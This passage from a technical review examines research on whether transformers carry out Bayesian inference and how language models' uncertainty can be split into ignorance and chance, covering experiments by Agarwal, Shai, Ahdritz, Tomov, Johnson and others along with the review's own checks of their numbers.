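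A larger discrepancy concerns the main result, an entropy error of 0.000075 bits on hidden-state tracking. In a comparison of architectures, the same paper gives the transformer's error on this task as 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the comparison used a smaller network, but they report about 2.7 million parameters for both networks. The more accurate one may have been larger than reported, because the dimensions they give for it (nine layers of width 256, with inner layers of 1,024) imply about 7 million parameters in a standard transformer. Training may also have differed. Both errors are far below the 0.4 bits of a network that fails, so they still support the conclusion that transformers can filter well. But the claim of near-exact agreement depends on one set-up, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

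### Regression, recall and four architectures

The third task was linear regression with three weights and a known noise variance of 0.25. After six examples, the transformer had to give probabilities for 41 ranges of y. Its KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for a feedforward network. For a normal distribution, 0.034 nats corresponds to a standard deviation 22% too large or a mean that is off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while 0.22 nats corresponds to a standard deviation 75% too large. The transformer's divergence was about 40 times as large as in the bijection task.

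The last task, associative recall, involves no uncertainty. The network received 16 cue–target pairs and then had to give the targets for three of the cues. The task tests whether a network can look up an arbitrary earlier item, which some kinds of inference require.

Agarwal and colleagues trained four kinds of network on tasks involving bijections, hidden states and recall. Mamba, like the older LSTM, carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. The current input controls how Mamba's memory changes.

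| | Bijections: entropy error | Hidden states: entropy error | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | Chance |

The researchers explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving an earlier item by its content. On their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and feedforward networks have none. The LSTM can solve the bijection task because a list of used outputs fits easily in its memory. Mamba's error on hidden-state tracking was half the transformer's, but it needed two and a half times as much training as the transformer to learn recall.

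The paper presents this scheme as a theorem, but its support comes from the experiments. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the scheme describes what each network learned under their training procedure. The paper tests each ability with only one task, so it is hard to separate the ability from the task's other demands. The networks also differed in size, with 3.77 million parameters for Mamba and 4.77 million for the LSTM, though the LSTM's larger size makes its failure more striking.

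### What happens when parts are removed

Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of trained transformers. In the bijection network, removing any one layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold. Removing a single attention head (a unit within a layer that selects information from earlier tokens) usually had a smaller effect, but removing one particular head in the first layer was especially damaging.

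For the hidden-state tracking task, they also trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was still small at the trained length, at 0.0016 bits, but rose to 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. The maximum entropy with five outcomes is 2.32 bits, so this version had failed almost completely. Two networks that look equally good at the trained length can behave very differently on longer sequences.

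The researchers infer three stages from these results and from measurements inside the networks. The first layer lays out the possible hypotheses, the middle layers rule out those that conflict with the evidence, and the last layers refine the probabilities. The ablations show only that the network depends on every layer. It can depend on a layer that doesn't perform a step of Bayes' rule, because the later layers were trained to work with that layer's output.

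Part of the evidence for the first stage is that the keys, the vectors attention uses to find each input, are nearly at right angles to one another. Their average absolute cosine was 0.052 in the bijection network, compared with a stated 0.082 for random vectors of 192 dimensions. But the standard formula √(2/(πd)) gives 0.058 for d = 192, and by that baseline the keys were only slightly closer to right angles than random vectors would be.

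### Choosing between kinds of process

Dalal and colleagues extended the method to identifying the kind of process that generated the data, which the original experiments left out. In one task, each sequence follows either a rotation, which adds the same number to every input modulo 16, or a random bijection. The two are equally likely at the start and remain so after one input-output pair. If a second pair shows the same shift, the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation, because a random bijection would produce that output only one time in 15. After a third matching pair, the odds are 210 to 1.

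A transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.12 bits when each token stood for the same number in every sequence. When the symbols had new meanings in each sequence, with their order given in a header, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger failed too. Relabelling doesn't change Bayes' rule, so the higher error shows a limit in what the network had learned to compute.

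The networks had difficulty combining the header with arithmetic. They reached 100% accuracy when trained on the kind of lookup the header requires, but only 18.6% on a task that also needed arithmetic, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The researchers also tried mappings that pair symbols up, so that if a leads to b then b leads to a. Recognizing such a mapping takes no arithmetic, and the error on these mappings was about 0.01 bits even when the symbols changed meaning every time.

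In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026), an independent group tested whether a network can apply Bayes' rule to combinations of evidence that it never had to use in training. Each short sequence contains a cause, which is positive or negative, and two effects, in random order. Each effect matches the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context, and each context has its own symbols. When this probability is 0.8, one positive effect makes a positive cause 80% likely. Two positive effects make it 94% likely (odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1), and two conflicting effects make it 50% likely.

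The researchers trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 parameters each. In one context, they never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects, so the networks had to transfer the rule from the other contexts to get this right. The KL divergence on these withheld cases was about ten times the overall average but far below that of a random baseline. The transfer was imperfect, but the networks had learned something more general than a table of answers for each context.

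### Beliefs inside the network

The coin experiments showed that a network's next prediction doesn't fully reveal its beliefs. For hidden Markov models, researchers have looked for these beliefs directly in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained each transformer on data from a single hidden Markov model. These networks received no header, so they had to learn the process during training and store it in their weights.

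The researchers then fitted a linear regression from the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, to the correct probabilities of the hidden states. In their first process, Mess3, the correct probabilities for the three hidden states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered the same fractal from 64 activations per token, and it also worked on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled the correct probabilities among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the regression could not have imposed it on arbitrary activations.

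In Mess3, the belief probabilities and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear regression can't show whether the network encodes anything beyond its next prediction. The second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the first, but the first bit still has to influence the prediction of the third.

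An observer who starts without knowing where the groups begin can be in 36 different states of belief, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network corresponded closely to distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and much less closely to distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

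Shai and colleagues argue that the network keeps such distinctions because they affect later predictions. For a recurrent network this follows from a theorem, since anything missing from its memory is lost. The theorem does not apply directly to a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens and work out the belief again. The belief also does not have to be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linearly readable belief. Their result therefore describes what training tends to produce. They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs that the regression recovered.

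They also cite work that found the same belief patterns in recurrent networks, so these networks can track hidden states when the process is always the same. This suggests another explanation for the LSTM's failure in the wind tunnel, where its error was no lower than the feedforward network's. The LSTM may have failed because it had to read a new process from the header each time and apply it at every step.

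Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether language models use belief states as well as represent them. They prompted six open language models with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, without a header, so the language models had to infer the process from the symbols. The researchers had chosen processes that the language models could predict well. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols, and after that a linear regression recovered the correct beliefs from their activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers replaced the belief part of the activations with a version that encoded the correct belief, but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated belief.

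### When a network keeps information it no longer needs

Not all of the belief information in a transformer reaches the output. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) measured how well a linear probe could recover the previous token from different layers of an ordinary transformer. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 nats at layer 12, the last layer, so the network abruptly lost much of this information just before its prediction.

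Further training can also make information unnecessary. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on hidden Markov models whose state had two parts, then rewarded the networks for choices that depended on only one part. They tested whether a probe could still recover the other part, whether it still affected the networks' choices, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for.

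The answers often differed. After a network was trained on a demonstrator's choices, a probe was 98% as good as before at recovering the part of the unneeded information that bears on the next token, but the network's choices were only 15% as sensitive to it. In other runs, the information's share of the variation fell by up to a factor of a thousand, but a probe could still recover it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original network preserved both the information and its effect on choices.

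Li and colleagues saw real erasure only when they trained some networks ten times as long with strong weight decay. Information that affected neither the reward nor the next token then fell to about 1% of its original level or less, except under the penalty, where 64% remained. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network uses what it encodes about its uncertainty. Testing this also requires changing the encoded belief and checking whether the output changes correctly, as Balcells and colleagues did.

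### When thousands of processes are possible

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, found predictions that clearly departed from the correct posterior predictive distribution. Their MetaHMM benchmark contains about 12,000 hidden Markov models built from shared parts. A list of discrete choices determines each model: which cycles the hidden states follow, in which direction and with what step size, and which symbols each group of states produces. Each sequence comes from one of these models but has no header identifying it, so the network has to infer both the model and its current state.

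The exact prediction can still be computed. For each candidate process, the forward algorithm gives a prediction for the next symbol and the probability of all the symbols so far. Bayes' rule converts the probabilities of the symbols so far into posterior probabilities for the processes. The posterior predictive distribution is the average of the processes' predictions, weighted by these posterior probabilities. For example, if two candidates remain, with posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and a given next symbol has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, the correct probability for that symbol is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

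Gagnon and colleagues trained transformers of four sizes on sequences of 200 symbols and measured the KL divergence from this reference, averaged over both directions. The divergence was almost zero for the first few symbols, rose to a peak, and then declined steadily. The peak was lower in larger networks but appeared at every size. Training more on short sequences did not help significantly.

The researchers conclude that transformers struggle when many processes remain plausible, because they spend about the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the inference is. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because it is greatest at the start of a sequence, where the networks were almost perfect. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that the networks memorize the statistics of very short sequences, which stops working after a few symbols because the number of possible sequences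 grows exponentially. Prediction would then be hardest where there are too many sequences to memorize and still too many plausible processes to average over easily.

This result is compatible with the wind-tunnel results. The header in Agarwal and colleagues' task removes all uncertainty about the process, and Dalal and colleagues' networks had to weigh only two kinds of process. The errors were small in both studies. MetaHMM requires an average over thousands of candidate processes, each with its own probability distribution over the hidden states. The number of candidates is the most likely reason for the different results, but the networks and training also differed between the studies. Training the same network on MetaHMM with and without a header that identifies the process would test this explanation directly.

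As a remedy, Gagnon and colleagues separated inferring the process from predicting the next symbol. They averaged a trained transformer's internal activations over a 100-symbol sequence and used the resulting list of numbers as a summary of the process. They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict other sequences from the same process, with this summary as an extra input. They also trained a diffusion model, a network that generates random samples, to produce plausible summaries from the first few symbols of a sequence. To make a prediction, the system draws several summaries, predicts the next symbol from each, and averages the results.

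In the example with two candidates, a single sample would give 0.9 or 0.1. The average of five samples would typically miss the correct 0.7 by about 0.15, and the average of 50 by about 0.05. The real system also improved with more samples. With five samples, a network with 1.1 million parameters came about as close to the exact reference as an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million parameters.

For the largest network, however, the ordinary transformer did better than the sampling system, no matter how many samples the system drew. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that this transformer was already so close to the reference that it was hard to improve on, but they don't rule out engineering problems. The parameter counts leave out the diffusion model, which the researchers deliberately made larger than necessary, so the gain for small networks doesn't show that sampling uses parameters more efficiently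 than a larger transformer does.

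## Fixed answers and random answers: telling ignorance from chance

A transformer's activations can encode which hypotheses are probable, but this does not show whether the network separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) built an artificial task in which some questions have a fixed answer that the network could learn and the others have a random answer that nobody could predict, so each question involves only one kind of uncertainty. They then tried the same idea on language models reading ordinary text.

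### Two kinds of question

Each question is a string of bits. The first bit marks the question as fixed or random, the others identify the question, and the answer is one more bit. For a fixed question, a fair coin flip decides the answer once, before training, and the answer never changes. For a random question, a new flip decides the answer every time the question appears.

| | Type bit | Question number | Answers on three appearances |
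|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | 0 | 00101011101011 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Random question | 1 | 01100100010110 | 0, 1, 1 |

A network that has never seen either question should give each answer a probability of 1/2. The resulting bit of entropy is entirely epistemic for the fixed question and entirely aleatoric for the random one. The contrast is sharper than the one between the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias, because seeing the answer to a fixed question once removes all uncertainty about it.

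### Putting an answer in the prompt

Ahdritz and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on prompts that contained several answered questions, followed by one for the model to answer. Sometimes the last question had appeared earlier in the prompt. If that question had a fixed answer, the model could repeat the earlier one, but if the answer was random, the earlier one didn't help predict it.

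Log loss rewards a network for treating the two types of question differently. If the network doesn't know the answer to a fixed question, copying the earlier answer with full confidence lowers its loss from 1 bit to 0. For a random question, any prediction other than 1/2 raises the expected loss.

The researchers gave the trained network a question on its own, then the same question preceded by a copy with an answer. Without the copy, the network assigned a probability of about 50% to each answer for every question. With the copy, it adopted the given answer if the question was one with a fixed answer, whether the given answer was right or wrong, but kept its original probabilities if the question was one with a random answer.

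Adopting the wrong answer is reasonable if the network has not memorized the right one, because answers to fixed questions earlier in the prompt were always right in training. It is less clear what the network should do if it has memorized the answer and the prompt contradicts it. This never happened in training, so the training loss does not determine the response. A network that copied the prompt's answer to every fixed question, memorized or not, would pass the test without any information about which answers it had failed to memorize.

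Ahdritz and colleagues show results for only two questions. They call the behaviour consistent but do not report how often the network copied, or explain why a network trained until convergence was still undecided about a question with a fixed answer. Fourteen bits can identify 16,384 questions, and a network of this size could easily store that many one-bit answers, so the fixed question was probably rare in training or absent from it.

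### What the marker gives away

The first bit makes the task much easier. A network can pass the test with a simple rule: if the bit is 0 and the same question appears earlier in the prompt, copy the answer, and otherwise output 1/2. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the network only has to notice what this bit determines. They present the task as evidence that transformers can copy selectively at all.

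The network had to learn what the bit means, since nothing in the data labels 0 as "knowable". But it did not have to work out which questions have stable answers, although a language model must do this with ordinary text. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can act on the difference between ignorance and chance, but does not show whether it can discover that difference.

The simplest variant would leave out the marker. Suppose half of the questions have fixed answers, half have random answers, and nothing else distinguishes them. If a new question appears once in the prompt with the answer 1, the probability that its next answer is also 1 should rise only to 3/4. There is a 1/2 chance that the question is fixed, in which case the answer will recur, and a 1/2 chance that it is random, in which case the answer recurs half of the time. If the question appears twice with the same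 answer, the probability that it is fixed rises to 2/3, and the probability of seeing that answer again rises to 5/6.

| Times the prompt gives the same answer | Fixed question, marked | Random question, marked | New question, no marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

A network that matched the last column would have learned to infer a question's type from its answers. But this variant cannot produce the most interesting kind of ignorance, which is knowing that a question has a fixed answer without knowing the answer. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Mongolia still knows that Mongolia has one. In this variant, a learner can find out that a question has a fixed answer only by seeing that answer repeatedly, and by then it also knows the answer.

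In a better variant, a hidden pattern in a question's bits would determine whether it is fixed or random. For example, the type could depend on whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The network would have to learn this pattern from which questions always have the same answer. Researchers could then test it on new questions, with an answer to each given in the prompt. If the network copied that answer with near certainty for fixed questions and ignored it for random ones, it would have learned to tell which questions have fixed answers before knowing those answers. If it gave the answer in the prompt a probability of 3/4 in both cases, it would have learned only that some questions are fixed.

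### A later experiment without a marker

The closest later experiment is in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers on true and false sequences. Each sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In words, a true sequence might be "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in a true sequence and random in a false one, and each subject's correct attribute stays fixed throughout training. The sequences aren't labeled as true or false, but a network that has memorized the first subject's correct attribute can infer the type.

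With 512 possible attributes and equal numbers of true and false sequences, a correct first attribute makes it 99.8% likely that the sequence is true, so the network should be almost certain of the second attribute. If the first attribute is wrong, the network has a 1-in-512 chance of guessing the second. Inferring whether a sequence is true or false saves up to 1 bit of loss on the second attribute when half of the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, as in the main experiments.

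The networks memorized the individual facts quickly. Over a longer period, their activations changed so that a linear classifier could tell true sequences from false ones, and this separation lowered the loss. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified one-layer network. The contributions of a subject and its correct attribute partly cancel, which leaves a shorter activation vector after a true pair. Normalization then rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies the rest of the signal in the shorter vector and makes the prediction of the second attribute more confident.

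The result shows that a transformer can infer from context whether answers are fixed or random. Ravfogel and colleagues also found some of this structure in real text. In annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent. In the experiment, however, the network identifies the type of sequence by comparing an answer with a fact it already knows, and the type is set for the whole sequence rather than for each question. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a network can recognize that an unfamiliar question has a fixed answer.

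### The prompt test on ordinary text

In ordinary text, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, "Sweden", while "Vänern is" has many. In early 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish such cases. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, they used a larger model from the same family to approximate them.

They selected tokens where the entropy of the smaller model's prediction fell within a narrow range, usually 2 to 3 bits. If the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, they labelled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic, because a better-informed model could predict the next token. If the two models' entropies were within 0.1 bits of each other, they labelled it aleatoric. They discarded the tokens in between. The main models were versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7, 30 and 65 billion parameters, and the main text came from Wikipedia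 articles created after the models' training data ended.

The in-context learning test adapts the artificial experiment to this setting:

1. Take a passage and the smaller model's most likely next tokens.
2. For each candidate token, build a new prompt that contains the passage, the candidate, a marker for the start of a new document, and the passage again.
3. Measure the entropy of the model's next prediction for each prompt, and keep the lowest value.

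A low value suggests that the model readily adopted one of the candidates, so the test classifies the model's original uncertainty as epistemic. The test needs no training, and it needs a larger model only to supply the labels for checking its results.

The researchers evaluated the test by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen epistemic token as more epistemic than a randomly chosen aleatoric one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The baseline uses the smaller model's original entropy as the score.

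| Smaller model | Larger model | Entropy range | Baseline AUC | Prompt test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 bits | 0.60 | 0.54 |
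| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 bits | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | 2–3 bits | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With LLaMA 7B, the test ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, so it detected a real but weak signal. With Pythia, an openly documented family of models, it performed close to chance because the models tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt.

The test needed a document marker to work well. In a separate comparison using LLaMA 7B and 30B, the AUC was 0.68 with a start-of-document marker, 0.62 with an end-of-document marker and 0.56 with neither. Ahdritz and colleagues explain that the marker makes the candidate look like evidence from another document. A second document about Vänern should agree on which country the lake is in, but it may use a different word after "Vänern is". The researchers suspect that Pythia failed because its training used document markers differently. If so,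 the test results depend on the format of a model's training data as well as the source of its uncertainty.

The researchers also used random tokens as hints instead of the likely candidates. The AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.61, so more than half of the advantage over guessing remained. The model may copy almost any hint when it lacks the answer, as the artificial network did, or repeating a passage may change the entropy for reasons unrelated to the hint. The test can't separate these explanations because it measures how concentrated the new prediction is, not whether it favours the supplied token.

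### Probes and their transfer

Ahdritz and colleagues got much better results by training linear probes to predict the labels from the smaller model's activations. They balanced the two classes and matched the tokens just before each prediction, so a probe could not succeed by learning, for instance, that predictions after a full stop are usually uncertain. They trained the probes on Wikipedia and tested them on other kinds of text without further training.

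| Text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The transfer suggests that the LLaMA probes used more than the peculiarities of Wikipedia, but some of their success could come from shallow cues. In Pythia 1.4B, first-layer activations already carried enough information for the task, before the network had done most of its processing. The researchers regard this result as a loose upper limit on what shallow cues could achieve.

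The scores above 0.9 also come from an easier problem than the one faced in practice, because the researchers discarded the intermediate cases. When they included these cases and divided the classes at 1 bit, the AUC of the linear probe for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83. In unbalanced text, the larger model's predictions are rarely confident on tokens where the smaller model's are uncertain. A nonlinear probe that estimated the larger model's entropy directly found only 14% of the cases below 1 bit, and 70% of the tokens it flagged were in fact below 1 bit.

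### What the larger model's labels confound

The labels show whether a particular larger model is confident, not whether the next token is knowable. If neither model knows a fact, the smaller model's ignorance counts as aleatoric. In one of the test's failures, the passage stopped after saying that a Yemeni sub-district "had a population of 3527". LLaMA 30B was unsure what came next, so the label was aleatoric, although whether the number had another digit was a matter of fact. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the aleatoric class includes chance, shared ignorance and mixtures of the two.

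The opposite error occurs when the larger model has memorized an unpredictable passage. It will be confident about the next word, so the smaller model's uncertainty will wrongly count as epistemic. Using new Wikipedia articles reduces this risk but doesn't help when neither model knows a fact. A more capable large model would know more facts but might also have memorized more text.

The probes therefore predict where a larger model would do better. This could be useful, but the labels are wrong for facts that neither model knows, and those facts are among the most likely to lead to false statements.

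The researchers tried to avoid using the larger model by writing prompts that they knew had either one correct answer, such as "Stockholm is located in", or many, such as "Sweden is home to". They took pairs of such prompts from Wikidata, a database of facts, but could not produce enough varied prompts or get the language models to respond as intended.

### Questions with several right answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) later built two sets of questions that each have several right answers. They estimated the true probability of each answer from how often facts occur together in text. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

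They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's distribution over answers. This measures the model's actual error, which differs slightly from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. For example, predicting 1/2 for a coin of unknown bias has no error if the coin happens to be fair. The error equals the epistemic part of the entropy, 0.28 bits, only when averaged over all possible biases.

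Tomov and colleagues proved that no calculation based only on a model's predicted distribution can determine this error. For any prediction over K possible answers, the error is zero if the prediction matches the truth. But the only right answer could be the one the model considers least likely. That answer has a predicted probability of at most 1/K, so the error would be at least log K. In the artificial task, a prediction of 1/2 for each of two answers has an error of 0 bits if the question is random and 1 bit if it is fixed. The marker bit supplied the information needed to distinguish these cases.

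The proof also explains why many uncertainty measures look successful on standard tests. When a question has only one right answer, the error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that answer. A spread-out prediction then always indicates ignorance. On the questions with several right answers, Tomov and colleagues found that existing methods did little better than guessing.

Ensembles do not solve the problem of telling ignorance from chance. If each network in an ensemble is certain of a different answer, the networks disagree as much as possible. Yet if all the answers are in fact equally probable, the ensemble's average prediction is exactly right.

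Measuring the aleatoric part separately raises a related problem. One method prompts a language model for several clarifications of an ambiguous question, has it answer each one, and compares the answers. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer may also give varied answers, so ignorance can look like ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) reports substantial correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of such methods and calls the effect "epistemic leakage". Estimating ambiguity from the clarifications alone consistently reduced the correlation.

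### Different kinds of uncertainty in activations

The proof by Tomov and colleagues leaves open whether a model's activations contain the missing information. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain why they might in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods. The model calculates its output probabilities from its activations, and this step can discard information about the question but cannot add any. In one example, a small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question every time it was sampled, but its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

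However, finding a direction associated with uncertainty does not show what kind of uncertainty it represents. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear probes to predict whether language models would answer questions correctly, using 16 question sets on topics including general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The best probes for each model and question set were between 44% and 89% accurate, with most clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. A probe trained on one set usually did little better than guessing on another, although probes transferred well between sets of mathematics problems and between some sets of factual questions.

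Different probes' directions were also nearly at right angles to each other. This is weaker evidence for separate kinds of uncertainty than the poor transfer, because probes fitted to limited, noisy data can point in different directions even when they detect the same signal. The "types" that Cohen and colleagues found correspond to subject matter, not to ignorance and chance. They also found that probes were not consistently better in larger models, but that training models to follow instructions often improved them.

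Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, estimated epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) and aleatoric uncertainty (chance) separately at every token of a model's written reasoning. Their epistemic measure is how strongly a token's probability would respond to small changes in the model's weights, and their aleatoric measures use the output probabilities. Together, the measures predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUC of up to 0.807, compared with about 0.78 for the aleatoric measures alone and slightly less for the epistemic measure alone. The measures therefore help to predict errors, but these results do not show that they separate ignorance from chance, because the mathematics and logic problems had definite answers and the experiment had no known correct value for either kind of uncertainty to compare the estimates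 with.

Another approach recovers an advantage of artificial tasks by creating the ignorance deliberately. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) made language models unsure of easy science questions, either by training them to do worse on those questions or by randomly disabling parts of their attention layers. They trained a linear probe on the altered model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct, then applied the probe to the original model on much harder questions. The probe was better calibrated on these than one trained on the original model, with little loss on easy questions.

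The activations that accompany artificial ignorance therefore resemble those that accompany real uncertainty closely enough for a probe to transfer. But a probe trained this way could respond to anything that makes a prediction spread out, including several valid answers. The questions that Tomov and colleagues built could test this. A probe that responds specifically to ignorance should give a low score when a model correctly spreads its probability over several right answers, and a high score when the model spreads it just as widely because it doesn't know the only right one.

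## Predicting two answers at once: measuring what a model does not know

Tomov and colleagues proved that a model's probabilities for a single answer aren't enough to tell how far those probabilities are from the true ones. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) got around this limit in *Experts Don't Cheat* by training a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first visible. If its probabilities already match the true ones, seeing the first answer can't improve its prediction of the second. Any improvement therefore means that the model was missing information about the question.

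### A worked example

Suppose a new coin flip decides each answer to a yes-or-no question. A well-calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and two answers to the same question are both "yes" with probability 0.25. Now suppose half of the questions always get a "yes" and half always get a "no", but the model can't distinguish them. Its probability of "yes" is still 0.5, but two answers to the same question now always agree, so both are "yes" with probability 0.5.

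The epistemic variance is the average squared distance between the model's probability and the true one. For a calibrated model it equals

P(yes, yes) − P(yes)²

This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the coin-flip questions and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the fixed ones. The 0.25 is correct for the fixed questions because their true probability is always 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from the prediction, and 0.5² = 0.25.

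| Questions the model can't tell apart | "Yes" | "Yes" after one "yes" | Both "yes" | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decided by coin flips | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Half always "yes", half always "no" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Equal mix of the two kinds above | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Flips of a coin with unknown bias | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

The variance describes a group of questions, not any single one. In the equal mix, the prediction of 1/2 is exactly right for the coin-flip questions and off by 1/2 for the others. The squared errors are therefore 0 and 1/4, and the variance is their average, 1/8.

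### Second-order calibration

Let p(y|x) be the true probability of answer y to question x, and group the questions that the model can't tell apart. Ordinary calibration requires the model's probability for y to equal the average of p(y|x) within each group. Second-order calibration also requires the model to correctly predict how p(y|x) varies within each group. With more than two possible answers, the model must predict the variance for each answer and the covariance for each pair of answers.

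Johnson and colleagues proved that predicting pairs of answers with ordinary calibration is equivalent to predicting single answers with second-order calibration. The two answers are independent given the question x, so the probability of y followed by y′ is p(y|x) p(y′|x). A calibrated pair predictor outputs the group average of this product. Subtracting the product of the group averages of p(y|x) and p(y′|x) leaves their covariance. Adding that product back recovers the pair prediction, which proves the converse. Ordinary log loss on pairs therefore rewards a model for learning its own epistemic variance.

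So if a model is calibrated on pairs, the expected squared difference between its prediction and the true probability equals the epistemic variance V it reports. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability is then within √(V/β) of the prediction for at least a fraction 1 − β of questions. For example, among questions where the model reports a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction.

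The guarantee holds only if the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution, the model is calibrated on pairs, and anyone choosing which questions or answers to check relies only on the model's outputs. The model need not be able to represent the true probabilities. In one test, the true probability oscillated too quickly for the models to fit. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian method) both gave low uncertainty estimates there despite fitting badly, whereas the pair-trained network's variance estimate matched its error.

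No real model is perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also proved a weaker guarantee for yes-or-no questions that holds for any model. It needs a separate set of questions with two answers each. Write each answer as 1 or 0 and multiply the model's two errors:

average of (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) = (p − p̂)²

Here p̂ is the model's probability and p is the true one. The chance parts of the two errors are independent, so they cancel on average when the errors are multiplied. Squaring a single error would give (p − p̂)² + p(1 − p) on average, which mixes ignorance with chance. If p̂ is 0.5, coin-flip answers produce products of +0.25 and −0.25 equally often, while fixed answers always produce +0.25. The researchers used these products to calculate how much to widen a model's intervals. The widened intervals cover most questions drawn at random, but they can be too narrow for particular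 kinds of question. The demonstration used a million pairs.

### False statements about the digits of π

For the language task, Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each followed by two independent replies. A hand-written grammar generated the replies, which were all true but varied in wording and content. They gave the digit, its spelling, the number of letters in its name, or whether it was even or odd. Early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the network could learn some digits and not others.

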